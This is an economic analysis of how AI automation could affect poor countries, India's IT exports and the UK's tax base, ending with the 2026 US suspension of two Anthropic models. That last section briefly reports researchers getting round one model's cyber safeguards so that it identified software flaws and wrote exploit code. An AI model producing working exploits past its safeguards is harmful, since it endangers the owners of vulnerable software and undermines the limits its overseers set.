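Here h is the number of years it takes the cost of machines to halve, and R is how many times higher the ratio of machine costs to labour costs is in the poor country than in the rich one. If costs halve every three years and the ratio is ten times higher, the delay is about ten years. Historical delays are somewhat shorter. Slow-adopting countries got the internet about six years after fast ones and mobile phones about eight years after, but heavy use took longer to spread.

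The delay eventually leaves income lower by a factor of e^(B × D), where B is the extra annual growth that automation brings and D is the length of the delay in years. If B is 16 percentage points and D is ten years, the factor is almost five. Coefficient Giving values the income lost over 25 years at about $1.2 quadrillion in today's terms, roughly 11 times annual world output. Adopting AI one year sooner would be worth $42.6 trillion. The table applies the formula to other assumptions.

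| Share of remaining human tasks automated | 5-year delay | 10-year delay | 20-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 3.1 times |
| 75% | 1.7 times | 2.7 times | 7.5 times |
| 100% | 2.2 times | 5.0 times | 24.5 times |

These figures compare poor countries with how they would have fared without the delay, not with how they are today. In the main scenario, the equations imply that their average income would still rise from $4,200 to about $22,000 in 25 years, compared with about $108,000 without the delay. The leading economies would become about 23 times as rich as today over the same period, so the ratio of their incomes to those of poor countries would more than quadruple.

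The estimate also overstates what better policy could achieve. In Coefficient Giving's example, a robot costs $50,000 a year and a worker in Lilongwe, Malawi, costs $2,000. If employers there adopted robots without delay, they would lose $48,000 a year on each one. Cheaper credit and electricity would shorten the delay, but some delay would still make economic sense while wages stayed low.

Many economists doubt that growth could come close to 18%, because a few essential tasks that still need people can hold back the rest. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) discusses a paper by Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti that makes this "weak links" argument and puts the gain in output at about 4% by 2040. Coefficient Giving replies that lower forecasts do not assume full automation, and that believers in AI have predicted its progress better than sceptics over the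 past five years. A good record of predicting what AI can do is weaker evidence about economic growth. The essay also concedes that its argument matters much less if robots can't do most physical work, since poor countries with many young workers could then specialise in that work.

The estimate of a ten-year delay may be too pessimistic. Strauss, in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, finds that middle-income countries use AI more than their incomes would predict, although using a chatbot is very different from automating a factory. But poor countries may never complete the transition. Like AI Frontiers, The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* warns that robots could end rich countries' need for cheap labour abroad. Latham-Proença acknowledges that weak institutions or missing equipment could reduce the eventual boost as well as delay it.

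The model leaves out trade and the ownership of machines. Trade could bring other countries some of the gains sooner, since a leading country building millions of robots would need a lot of copper and other minerals. Foreign ownership would reduce the gains. If an American company owned the robots in a Malawian factory, their production would count towards Malawi's output, but much of the profit would go to the United States.

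In the model, the gap stops growing after 25 years but never closes. Coefficient Giving thinks poor countries could close it if the leaders' growth slowed again, or if later growth came from ideas that anyone could copy for free. It is reluctant to count on the second possibility because most of the gains in its scenario come from machines that poor countries would have to buy.

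## What would it do to India?

India earns much of its foreign currency by doing office work for companies in richer countries. Its information technology (IT) services firms write and maintain software, run clients' computer systems and staff their call centres. *The great IT reset* (Singh, 2026) puts the industry's revenue at $315 billion a year and its staff at nearly 6 million. They make up only about 1% of Indian workers, so if AI took all their jobs, the national employment figures would change little, but the trade figures would change far more.

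In the year to March 2026, India imported $337 billion more in goods than it exported, according to the Reserve Bank of India's *Developments in India's Balance of Payments during the Fourth Quarter* (2026). It exported $421 billion of services and imported $205 billion, and this surplus covered almost two thirds of the deficit in goods. Another $144 billion came mostly from remittances, the money that Indians working abroad send home. After paying foreigners their interest and profits, India had a current account deficit of $25 billion, or 0.6% of its output. A country with such a deficit has to borrow abroad, attract foreign investors or draw on its reserves of foreign currency. India drew $24 billion from its reserves that year.

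About half of the services income comes from IT and related office work. These exports came to $221 billion, according to the Reserve Bank's annual survey of exporters, as described in Mint's *India's software exports rise 8.2% to $221.4 billion in FY26*. IT services made up $147 billion of this, and business-process outsourcing, which includes call centres, payroll and claims handling, made up another $56 billion. American customers bought 54% of the total and British customers 15%. If the United States became the leading country, the largest customer for these exports would own the systems that could replace the Indian staff who produce them.

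About 46% of Indian workers were in farming and 11% in manufacturing in 2023-24, according to the government's labour force survey. Software can't directly replace many of them, but they buy diesel, cooking gas and fertiliser, much of which India imports.

### Fewer new jobs, more exports

For decades Indian IT firms grew by hiring more engineers and charging clients for their time. AI reduces the time a project takes. Singh reports that the consultancy UnearthInsight estimates some contracts now need 20–25% less work, so a contract once worth $100 might be repriced at $75–80. About 60% of the industry's work is still tied to billable hours, so much of the saving goes to the client. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Reshapes India's IT Services Sector Contracts* (2026) cites an August Reuters report that clients were demanding steep price cuts and that some were using AI to bring work in-house.

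Hiring has slowed sharply. The industry added 445,000 jobs in the year to March 2022 but only 135,000 in the year to March 2026, according to Nasscom, its trade body. Its yearly intake of new graduates fell from a peak of about 380,000 to 180,000. The comparison exaggerates AI's effect because firms hired too many people during the pandemic boom, as the co-founder of the staffing firm Xpheno points out in Financial Express' *Why the traditional hiring pyramid is shrinking*. But he also thinks AI is reducing the need for junior engineers. The industry's workforce is still growing by a little over 2% a year.

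Xpheno also supplied a more alarming figure to Amar Ujala's *एआई बना संकट* (2026), which reports that six large firms lost 24,422 employees in the year to October 2026, a fall of 3% to 797,722, and names AI as a main cause. The 797,722 can't include all their staff, because four of the six employed about 1.4 million people in September, according to company filings reported in People Matters' *Indian IT hiring in Q2*. The Malayalam newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) describes the fall as one in IT and engineering divisions, which would explain the smaller total. Infosys and Wipro, two of the six, each had slightly more staff in September than a year earlier. The Xpheno figure may show which kind of work is shrinking, but it doesn't measure how many jobs the six companies have cut.

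TCS did shrink, but then started growing again. Its workforce fell from 607,979 in March 2025 to 584,519 in March 2026, according to OneMint (2026), a personal finance site that cites company disclosures. TCS (2026) reported 593,798 employees at the end of June, and the September figure was higher again but still below March 2025. India's five largest IT firms together added a net 16,055 people between April and September, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak*. Free Press Journal's *Indian IT Giants Add 14,000 Employees In Q2* gives 24,398, partly because it has a higher figure for Tech Mahindra.

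Exports are growing faster than employment. According to the Reserve Bank of India's survey, IT services exports rose by almost 12% in 2025-26. Total software exports, which include sales by Indian companies' foreign branches, rose by 9.5%, compared with 6.5% the year before. Clients have not replaced Indian programmers on a large scale.

Call centres and other outsourced office work are doing less well. Judging by the survey figures, these exports rose only from $55.8 billion to $56 billion, so they probably fell after inflation. You would expect this if AI had started to replace routine customer service, which is one of the easiest kinds of work to automate. But one flat year is weak evidence, and clients may have had other reasons to spend less.

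The largest Indian firms are also missing much of the growth. Business Standard's *India's software services exports boom leaves IT companies behind* (2026) finds that the revenue of the ten largest listed IT firms rose by 3.6% in 2025-26, while software exports rose by 12.8% to $204 billion in the balance-of-payments data. Nasscom's broader count of technology exports is $264 billion. The ten firms' revenue was equal to 72% of software exports in 2017-18 but 46% in 2025-26. A likely reason is that multinational companies have set up their own offices in India, known as global capability centres, to do work they used to give to contractors. Foreign IT firms are expanding there too. Mint's *Early, contrarian AI trend has global IT firms hiring more in India* reports that Capgemini, Cognizant and EPAM all had more staff in India at the end of 2025 than a year earlier, although Capgemini gained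 about 44,000 by buying another company.

This keeps the wages in India but leaves the decision to automate with a foreign parent company. According to Amar Ujala, for instance, Barclays plans to cut about 5,000 jobs worldwide while using more AI, and India is its second-largest base.

Nasscom, India's IT trade body, expects the industry to recover after a difficult period. In its November report, described in ETV Bharat's *AI May Shrink Traditional IT Maintenance, Call Centre Markets, Impact Hiring* (2026), it says the industry has entered a "reset" of 12 to 18 months. It expects AI to shrink call-centre and software maintenance work, but also to make custom software cheap enough for smaller businesses and create work modernising old systems. Nasscom has an interest in reassuring investors, but its argument is sound as long as clients still need people to do the new work.

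Nasscom also says that revenue no longer depends on headcount as it once did. Gaurav Vasu, UnearthInsight's chief executive, disagrees, and told Business Standard that the relationship was still largely linear, so staff numbers were growing slowly because revenue was. If he is right, weak demand explains much of the fall in hiring, and jobs could return when clients start spending again. On Nasscom's account, exports could recover without the jobs returning.

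### If American systems did the work

The table shows what India would lose if foreign clients used American AI in place of half, or all, of the IT and business-process services they buy from India. The calculations use the 2025-26 figures and an economy of about $4 trillion, with everything else unchanged.

| | Actual, 2025-26 | Half replaced | All replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT and business-process exports | $203 billion | $102 billion | 0 |
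| Surplus in services | $217 billion | $115 billion | $14 billion |
| Current account deficit | $25 billion | $127 billion | $228 billion |
| Deficit as a share of output | 0.6% | 3.2% | 5.7% |
| Rise in goods exports needed to make up the loss | – | 23% | 46% |

India has run deficits as large as the one in the middle column. The deficit was about 3% of output in 1990-91, when the country nearly ran out of foreign currency, and 4.8% in 2012-13, shortly before the rupee lost about a fifth of its value in a few months. India is better prepared now, with reserves of more than $600 billion, enough to cover the loss of all these exports for about three years. But if the exports never come back, reserves can only delay a shortage of foreign currency. The loss of exports might also drive away foreign investors, who already withdrew a net $16 billion from Indian shares and bonds in 2025-26.

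The calculation overstates the loss in some ways. Indian IT firms would no longer need the foreign software and equipment they buy now. Multinationals would have less profit to take home from their Indian offices, and households would be poorer and buy fewer imported goods. But the calculation also leaves out the fees that Indian banks and shops would probably pay to rent American AI, which would add to the import bill.

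Remittances could also fall, because many Indians in the United States work in technology. A Reserve Bank survey found that 28% of remittances came from the United States in 2023-24, which would be roughly $43 billion a year at the current level of remittances. If American employers automated these jobs and half of that money stopped coming, India would lose about another $21 billion a year. People Matters' *India's tech hiring drops to 28-month low* cites a warning from Xpheno that more technology workers might return from the United States this year than move there, mainly because of uncertainty over visas. They would return to a weak market, where advertised technology jobs for people with up to two years' experience were down 44% in June from a year earlier.

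Export figures might not show the loss at first. Suppose an Indian firm used to charge an American bank $100 for a project and paid nearly all of it to people in India. It now charges $80 and pays $50 of that to an American AI company. India's recorded exports have fallen by 20%, but the amount it keeps has fallen by about 70%. HCLTech has already set up a unit with Anthropic to build Claude-based AI agents for businesses. Such partnerships may be the best option available to an Indian firm, but the rise in IT exports is good news for India only if most of the money stays there. India's total spending on foreign services rose by only 3% in 2025-26, so there is little sign so far that AI fees are offsetting the gains.

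People outside the industry would notice quickly. TCS and Infosys alone spend about ₹2.7 trillion ($28 billion) a year on their employees, some of whom work abroad. Those in India spend much of their pay on rent, school fees, drivers, cleaners and restaurant meals in cities such as Bengaluru, Hyderabad and Pune. If those salaries stopped, builders there would have unsold flats, and banks would have home loans that borrowers couldn't repay. Private engineering colleges would struggle to fill their places, because many families pay the fees in the hope of an IT job. The government would also lose income tax from some of the fairly few Indians who pay it.

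The rest of the country would feel the effects mainly through a weaker rupee. India spends $120 billion a year more on importing oil and oil products than it earns from exporting them, and those imports would cost more in rupees. A farmer in Bihar would then pay more to run his diesel irrigation pump, unless the government subsidised the fuel while its own revenue was falling. He would still have food, because India grows most of what it eats. That makes it safer than the crowded, food-importing countries that Korinek and Stiglitz worry about.

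### Factories and robots

India needs far more jobs than its IT industry has ever provided. The finance ministry's Economic Survey for 2023-24 estimated that the country needed to create about 7.85 million jobs a year outside farming until 2030. The IT industry added 135,000 jobs in 2025-26, less than 2% of that number, and 445,000 in its record year, less than 6%. About half of Indians are under 30. Many Indians who want to leave farming lack the education for office work, and South Korea moved people like them into factories.

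Automating only office work might even help India do the same. A weaker rupee would help its manufacturers, and a leading country with plenty of AI but few robots would have a use for India's hundreds of millions of workers. But Indian factories are not growing fast enough to replace the lost exports soon. Goods exports other than oil products rose by 3.6% in 2025-26, and at that rate they would take about 12 years to grow by $203 billion.

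Cheap robots could arrive before then. An Indian factory worker who earns ₹15,000 a month costs about $1,900 a year at 95 rupees to the dollar. The robot in the garment factory example costs about $1,700 a year for each worker it replaces, so her employer would buy it. If the dollar then rose by 25% against the rupee, she would cost about $1,500 and could keep her job, although her wages would buy less imported fuel. But if the robot's cost halved, the rupee would have to lose more than half its value to save her job. Her pay in dollars would have to fall further each time robots improved.

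If all labour were automated, machines would do farm work too. A family that owned even two acres would still have something scarce, and might do well if land became more valuable. Landless labourers would have nothing comparable to sell. India might then produce more food and goods than ever while much of its population could not earn the money to buy them. To support these people, the government would have to tax the owners of land and machines, some of whom might be American.

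### What India has to work with

India's largest advantage is its population of more than 1.4 billion. Most Indians sell their work to other Indians, so they don't depend directly on foreign clients. Indian customers buy only about a sixth of what the country's technology industry produces, and they could buy much more if AI makes software cheaper. The gains could be large where skilled people are scarce. In a village without a doctor, an AI system could diagnose illness without putting a doctor out of work, and a child at a poor school might learn more from an AI tutor than she does now.

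India also has several million people who know how large companies' computer systems work, and many of them already use AI. India uses Claude.ai more than any other country except the United States. Its national identity and digital payment systems could help a government deliver AI services, or cash, to almost everyone. These systems also produce a lot of data, though privacy rules limit its use. Much of the valuable data that Indian IT firms handle belongs to their foreign clients.

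NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, has published a roadmap for jobs in technology services, prepared with Nasscom and the Boston Consulting Group. According to OneMint, the roadmap describes two paths to 2031. On one, automation puts 1.5 million jobs at risk, equal to about a quarter of the industry's current staff. On the other, the industry creates 2.5 million new jobs, provided India trains enough people with AI skills.

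Retraining may not help the people who lose their jobs. OneMint also cites a study by the bank Nomura, which looked at 69 cases of corporate hiring and job cuts in India since 2022 and found 83,100 AI-related hires and 31,921 job losses linked to AI. But more than 90% of the new jobs were in specialised technical fields, while about 60% of the cuts were in financial operations, customer support, data processing and older kinds of software testing. A call-centre worker can't easily become a data engineer. The roadmap's better path also depends on AI creating work that only people can do, so it offers little guidance if machines can do the new jobs too.

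The government's main programme for building AI capacity is the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024 with a five-year budget of ₹10,372 crore (then about $1.25 billion). That is about 1% of private AI investment in the United States in 2024. The mission rents out computing power at subsidised prices and supports Indian companies that train models, particularly for Indian languages. By late 2025 it had assembled about 38,000 AI chips. If each chip could do the work of ten people, which is only a guess, they could replace 380,000 workers, or about 6% of the IT industry's staff.

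These sums are central to a dispute over whether India should try to build every part of AI itself, from chips and data centres to models and products. Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of Infosys, argued in 2024 that India should leave building large models to Silicon Valley and concentrate on using them. Aravind Srinivas, the Indian-born chief executive of the American AI company Perplexity, replied that India needed to learn to train models as well. Those who share his view worry that a country that only rents AI depends on its supplier's prices and goodwill, and never learns to manage without that supplier.

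India has so far sold its engineers' time much more successfully than its own software. Software products made up only $6.4 billion of its exports in 2025-26, about 3% of the total, and their sales fell by about 6% while IT services grew, according to Mint. That supports the case for owning more of the technology, but also suggests that doing so will be hard.

Nilekani has the better argument about cost, at least while others give good models away. Open-weight models are about half a year behind the best American ones, so India can get most of the capability for the price of the chips to run them. Building data centres and keeping enough skilled people to adapt those models seems a better use of $1.25 billion than trying to match the largest American developers. The argument gets weaker if Chinese companies stop publishing their models, or if being half a year behind starts to mean a much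 larger gap in capability.

Neither strategy would bring back the exports. An American bank that can automate its accounts at home has no reason to send them to Pune, whether the computers in Pune run an Indian model or a Chinese one. An Indian model that could do the bank's work could also replace the Indian accountants. But if Indian companies owned the model and the machines it ran on, more of the profit would stay in India, where the government could tax it.

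## What would it do to the United Kingdom?

The United Kingdom also pays for many of its imports by doing desk work for foreigners. The country exported about £500 billion of services in 2024, according to the Office for National Statistics. Its surplus in services was nearly £200 billion, which covered most of its deficit in goods. Finance, law, accounting, consulting, software and similar work made up roughly 70% of service exports, or two fifths of all exports. American customers bought more than a quarter of the service exports.

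Desk work is also a larger part of the domestic economy in Britain than in India. Finance, professional services, and information and communication produce nearly a quarter of British output and employ about one worker in six. If foreign clients replaced a quarter of the desk work they buy from Britain with American AI, Britain would lose almost £90 billion a year in export income, close to 3% of its output. The pound would probably fall, which would make food more expensive because Britain imports about two fifths of what it eats.

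The British government also depends heavily on taxing salaries. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the official forecaster, expects the public sector to raise £1,316 billion in 2026-27, according to its *Brief guide to the public finances* (2026). About £580 billion of that, or 44%, should come from income tax and National Insurance, a tax on earnings that employees and employers both pay. Tax Policy Associates' *A Jenga tower* (2026), which leaves out income tax on dividends, savings and rents, puts taxes on employment at 46% of all tax.

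The House of Commons Library calculates that the 10% of income taxpayers with the largest incomes pay over 60% of income tax. Many of them work in London's banks, law firms and consultancies. Replacing a thousand well-paid lawyers would therefore cost the government far more in lost tax than replacing a thousand warehouse workers. The loss would also affect hospitals and schools in poorer regions, which London's taxes help to fund.

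### The tax on one job

Suppose a construction company in Leeds pays an accountant £40,000 a year. At 2025-26 rates, she pays £5,486 in income tax and £2,194 in National Insurance, and the company pays another £5,250 in National Insurance. The government collects about £12,900, and employing her costs the company £45,250.

An American AI agent then replaces her for £8,000 a year. If the company keeps the £37,250 saving as profit, it pays 25% corporation tax on it, or about £9,300. If the seller charges £36,000 instead, the saving is only £9,250 and the tax about £2,300. Even if the agent cost nothing, corporation tax on the full £45,250 would raise only about £11,300, which would not make up for the lost tax.

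The result also depends on what happens to the accountant. Universal Credit, the main benefit for people without work, paid a single adult aged 25 or over about £4,800 in 2025-26, before any help with rent. The table shows how the government's yearly finances would change.

| | Agent costs £8,000 | Agent costs £36,000 |
|---|---|---|
| She finds no work | −£3,600 | −£10,600 |
| She finds no work and claims Universal Credit | −£8,400 | −£15,400 |
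| She takes a job at £28,000 | +£4,200 | −£2,800 |

With the cheap agent, the government gains if she finds another job, even one that pays £12,000 less, because it can tax both her new salary and the company's extra profit. With the expensive agent, most of the saving goes to the American seller, and the government loses in every case.

The example assumes that the company keeps the whole saving. If competition forces it to cut its prices, the extra profit disappears, and so does the corporation tax on it. Its customers would have more money to spend, and the government would recover some of the loss by taxing that spending and the firms that benefit from it. But the accountant would spend less. If value-added tax (VAT) takes 8% of her take-home pay, the government would lose up to another £2,600 a year.

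The government may also tax the profit a second time, when the company pays it to its owners. With the £8,000 agent, about £27,900 is left after corporation tax. A higher-rate taxpayer who received it as a dividend would owe about £9,400, which together with the £9,300 of corporation tax would more than cover the £12,900 lost on the salary. This could happen at a family firm. But foreigners own more than half of the shares in companies listed in London, and British pension funds and tax-free savings accounts hold many of the rest.

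Most British firms can reclaim the 20% VAT they pay on services, but banks and insurers mostly can't, because they don't charge VAT on most of what they sell. An insurer that rented the £36,000 agent would pay another £7,200 in VAT, and the government's loss would fall from £10,600 to about £5,200. The tax would also give the insurer a reason to keep its staff that law firms and consultancies wouldn't have, since they charge VAT and can reclaim it.

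A tax on the American seller could recover some of the money too. Britain introduced a digital services tax in 2020, at 2% of revenue from search engines, social media and online marketplaces. If the government extended it to AI agents, it would collect £720 a year from the seller of the £36,000 agent. The government would need a rate of almost 30% to replace what it lost. Even a low rate could provoke the tariffs that President Trump has threatened.

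These losses could quickly become serious. If a million workers on £40,000 (less than 3% of the workforce) lost their jobs to agents that cost £36,000, and all of them claimed Universal Credit, the government would be about £15.4 billion a year worse off. That is slightly more than the £15 billion margin by which the OBR expects it to meet its main borrowing rule in 2029-30.

### If wages shrank across the economy

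In July, the OBR (2026) modelled a larger but much slower change. In its scenario, wages fall from 40% of output in 2030-31 to 20% in 2075-76, while total output stays the same as in its main projection. Taxes take an average of 46% of wages and 27% of profits, so moving a fifth of output from wages to profits costs the government nearly 4% of output. In today's economy that would be about £120 billion a year, more than the £95 billion day-to-day budget of the Department for Education.

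The OBR describes this scenario as near the upper end of what economists have modelled, though full labour automation would reduce wages much further. The scenario also assumes that existing British taxes apply to all the new profits. The OBR lists gains that go offshore as a separate risk and doesn't estimate their size. If half of the lost wages became revenue for American firms that paid no British tax, the OBR's tax rates imply a loss of tax revenue of about 6.5% of output, or more than £200 billion a year today.

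Growth could make up for some of this. In the OBR's scenario, the economy would have to be about 11% larger to raise as much tax as before. The OBR's central estimate is that AI will add 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, which would make output only 2% larger by the end. Its most optimistic case, 0.8 points a year, would make output 8% larger. Some of the extra revenue would have to pay for benefits and retraining.

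The past also gives some reason for optimism. Workers' share of British output has stayed at around 55% since the mid-1980s, on a broader measure that includes employers' contributions and the income of the self-employed. Computers and the internet spread through offices in those years, destroying some jobs and creating others. This precedent is reassuring only as long as there is still work that people can do better or more cheaply than AI.

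American growth could hurt the British government's finances even if no British worker lost a job. If investors could earn very high returns on American data centres, they would lend to Britain only at higher interest rates. The government owes about £3.1 trillion. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) estimates that a rise of one percentage point in interest rates could add £16 billion to the cost of that debt.

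### Jobs so far

The clearest British evidence comes from a 2025 study of employment by Bouke Klein Teeselink of King's College London, which compared firms by the share of their employees' work that systems like ChatGPT could do. After ChatGPT's release, employment at the highly exposed firms fell by about 4.5% relative to other firms, and employment in junior posts fell by almost 6%. The pattern is similar in American payroll records. But in both countries, many exposed firms had hired heavily during the pandemic and might have slowed their hiring anyway.

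Youth employment has fallen in two of the industries that matter most to Britain's exports. Freedom Bunker's *Barclays To Axe 5,000 Jobs As Britain’s Youth Employment Crisis Deepens* (2026), which reposts a Bloomberg report, cites figures from the Boston Consulting Group. Between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, the number of young people on payrolls fell by 30% in information and communication and by 10% in finance. Together, the two industries lost about 45,000 young employees, leaving 163,000. Raoul Ruparel of the consultancy doubts that AI explains the whole decline, because much of it came in 2023 and 2024, before today's more capable tools were available. He suspects that remote work also contributed by making it harder to train beginners.

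Others blame the government for the weak labour market. In *Five lessons from the OBR forecasts*, Boboc (2026) writes that youth unemployment is at its highest since 2011 and blames minimum wage increases and new employment law. Boboc is chief economist of the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank. The government also raised employers' National Insurance in April 2025, which added almost £1,000 a year to the cost of employing someone on £40,000. Such policies could reinforce the effect of AI, since employers pay no National Insurance on software.

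Barclays expects to have cut 5,000 jobs, equal to 5% of its worldwide staff, by the end of 2026, according to LBC's *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs this year* (2026). Most of the jobs are in operations and support, and the bank says AI lets it manage with fewer software developers. But its chief executive, C. S. Venkatakrishnan, called AI "the icing on the cake" and attributed most of the efficiency gains so far to years of simplifying and modernising the bank's computer systems.

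ITWeb's *Barclays calls AI ‘icing on the cake’ as it culls jobs* (2026) reports that Barclays' restructuring should save more than £1.1 billion in 2027. That would be £220,000 for each job cut, so much of the saving must come from other sources. The bank's third-quarter profit rose by 12%, so poor business does not explain the cuts. If the bank has replaced staff with better systems, the government should now be collecting more tax on its profits and less on its payroll.

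Official forecasters have so far seen no clear sign of AI replacing workers on a large scale. The OBR judged in March that AI's effect on the labour market was "not yet clear" and that a weak economy had probably caused most of the recent rise in unemployment, according to FE News. LBC's *Inflation to surge beyond forecasts as UK economy set for growth slowdown* (2026) reports that in October the OBR forecast unemployment of 5% in 2026 and 5.1% in 2027, falling to 4.5% by 2029. Yet the OBR also thinks that within ten years AI could take over the work of around 10% of the labour force, or about 3.7 million people, and assist another 30%. Its unemployment forecast therefore seems to depend on most of the affected workers keeping their jobs or finding new ones.

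### Shares, researchers and early adoption

British savers would get some of the American profits back, because many workplace pensions invest heavily in American shares. Nobody knows the exact amount, partly because international statistics include shares that London firms hold for foreign clients. Suppose British pension funds and households own 2% of the American stock market, which is a guess. If AI raised the after-tax profits of American companies by $2 trillion a year, their portion would be $40 billion (about £30 billion). That is nearly 1% of British output and equals the salaries of 750,000 people on £40,000.

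The money would mostly go to people who were already well off. In the official wealth survey for 2018–20, the richest tenth of households held 43% of all wealth and the poorer half held 9%. If the £30 billion were divided the same way, a household in the richest tenth would gain about £4,600 a year on average, and one in the poorer half about £190. Share ownership is more unequal than wealth as a whole, so the difference would probably be larger.

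Age also affects who would benefit. A 23-year-old who can't find a first job in a bank has almost nothing in a pension fund, and can't withdraw any of it for more than thirty years. Many older workers have been promised a fixed pension, so higher share prices would mainly help the employers that guarantee it. The government would also have to wait for its revenue, because these returns aren't taxed until members draw their pensions. The £30 billion would add usefully to national income but would do little to replace this year's payroll taxes.

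London's AI researchers are another source of income. Google DeepMind, one of the world's leading AI laboratories, has its headquarters there. A researcher on £300,000 a year generates about £173,000 in income tax and National Insurance, as much as 13 accountants on £40,000. But Google has owned DeepMind since 2014, so the profits from its inventions go to an American company. AI research is also one of the first kinds of work that AI companies are trying to automate. Britain's research base might help it understand and adopt new systems early, but employ fewer and fewer people.

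Adopting AI early could help the United Kingdom in the years before machines can do whole jobs. A London law firm that used AI to prepare contracts in half the time could cut its prices and, if that won it enough foreign clients, keep all its lawyers. Leicht expects workers who use AI well to be harder to replace, and nothing in his argument limits that advantage to Americans. The OBR's central estimate implies an economy about £64 billion larger after ten years, at today's prices. If the government collected its usual 38% of that, it would gain £24 billion a year, enough to cover the loss of more than a million jobs in the worst case in the table above. But using AI well would no longer protect the law firm once its clients could buy the same legal work directly from an American AI company.

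### Britain's own AI

The government is trying to build and own more of the technology itself. In July 2025 it opened Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 AI chips, and promised up to £2 billion to expand public computing power for AI twentyfold by 2030. In June 2026 then prime minister Keir Starmer announced a strategy for domestic computing power and £1.1 billion for the chip industry, according to Computer Weekly's *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment* (2026).

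The separate £500 million UK Sovereign AI Fund invests public money in British AI companies. It also offers start-ups up to a million hours of chip time, which is about what 114 chips would provide running for a year. In November the fund joined a funding round of more than £500 million for Fractile, a company that designs AI chips in Bristol and London. The other investors included CapitalG, which belongs to Google's parent company. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) puts Fractile's value at over £5 billion. At that price, the fund's largest advertised investment, £20 million, would buy less than 0.4% of the company.

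The autumn Budget added more than £700 million for AI. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) divides this into over £415 million for security, £140 million for sovereign AI and related projects, and over £120 million for spreading AI through the economy. The largest single item is £165 million for a biosecurity initiative. OpenAI and Anthropic will also provide the initiative with up to £200 million in credits and model access, so even a programme meant to protect the country would rely heavily on American systems.

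In December, the government announced the first two contracts in a £180 million programme that makes it an early customer for British AI firms. Arondite will help the armed forces run AI across their systems, and Doubleword will try to make the government's computing cheaper. The firms keep the intellectual property they create, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026).

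These commitments overlap and cover different periods, but even added together they come to less than £5 billion. Private investors put $109 billion, or about £80 billion, into American AI in 2024 alone. In September 2025, Microsoft promised to spend $30 billion in Britain by 2028, partly on a supercomputer with more than 23,000 chips, over four times as many as Isambard-AI has. British workers will build and maintain such data centres, and the government can tax part of the income the centres generate, but Microsoft will own the machines.

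Ministers argue that Britain doesn't have to match this spending. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, has complained that others build industries and wealth on British scientific ideas, and wants Britain to keep more of both. Baroness Lloyd, speaking for the government in the House of Lords, said it aimed to offer "technologies that no one else can do without". She was responding to concern over American suppliers after a US order in June 2026 led Anthropic to suspend two models, as Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* reports.

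Critics mostly want the government to go further. UKAI, a trade body for British AI firms, warned before the Budget that Britain risked "becoming a vassal state" by relying on foreign technology, according to ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026). techUK welcomed the package but called the money for sovereign AI "modest by global AI investment standards".

The ministers' strategy is a reasonable way to gain bargaining power, because a small country can matter a great deal if it makes one component that everyone needs. ASML gives the Netherlands that kind of importance. But Fractile is still developing its chips, and Britain has often failed to keep companies that succeeded. The Cabinet Office cites the chip designer Arm as a British achievement, yet Japan's SoftBank bought it in 2016.

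The programmes are far too small to replace lost taxes. In the example above, losing a million jobs costs the government £15.4 billion a year. To earn that much at a return of 5%, it would need to invest about £310 billion, and its AI fund has £500 million. The fund could grow many times over if one investment did as well as an early stake in Google, but the government would be relying on luck to pay for public services.

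## What power comes from being able to cut others off?

A country that rents AI from American companies can use it only as long as the American government allows. On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models, and the company switched both off worldwide. This was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note to clients from the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

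### The suspension of June 2026

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, which refuses many requests that could help a cyberattack. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, who use it to find weaknesses in their own software. The project had recently grown to roughly 200 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*.

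The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans too. Its older models remained available.

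The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic later traced the concern to researchers at Amazon, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could write the same code, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, the order denied foreigners a capability they could already get from a Chinese model, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

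Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security notes that Commerce has regularly used such letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. This time it cited a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technology, and a rule about exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for using these grounds against all foreigners.

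It is also doubtful that letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. The user receives only the model's answers, and the department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. The government could reply that foreigners can copy a model through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers that argument weak, because the rules let companies share finished programs with foreigners in the United States even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from such programs. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but a lawsuit is little help to a foreign firm that has lost access in a single evening.

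On 26 June Commerce let a group of approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, nearly 19 days after the order. Glasswing's foreign members still had to wait for Mythos 5.

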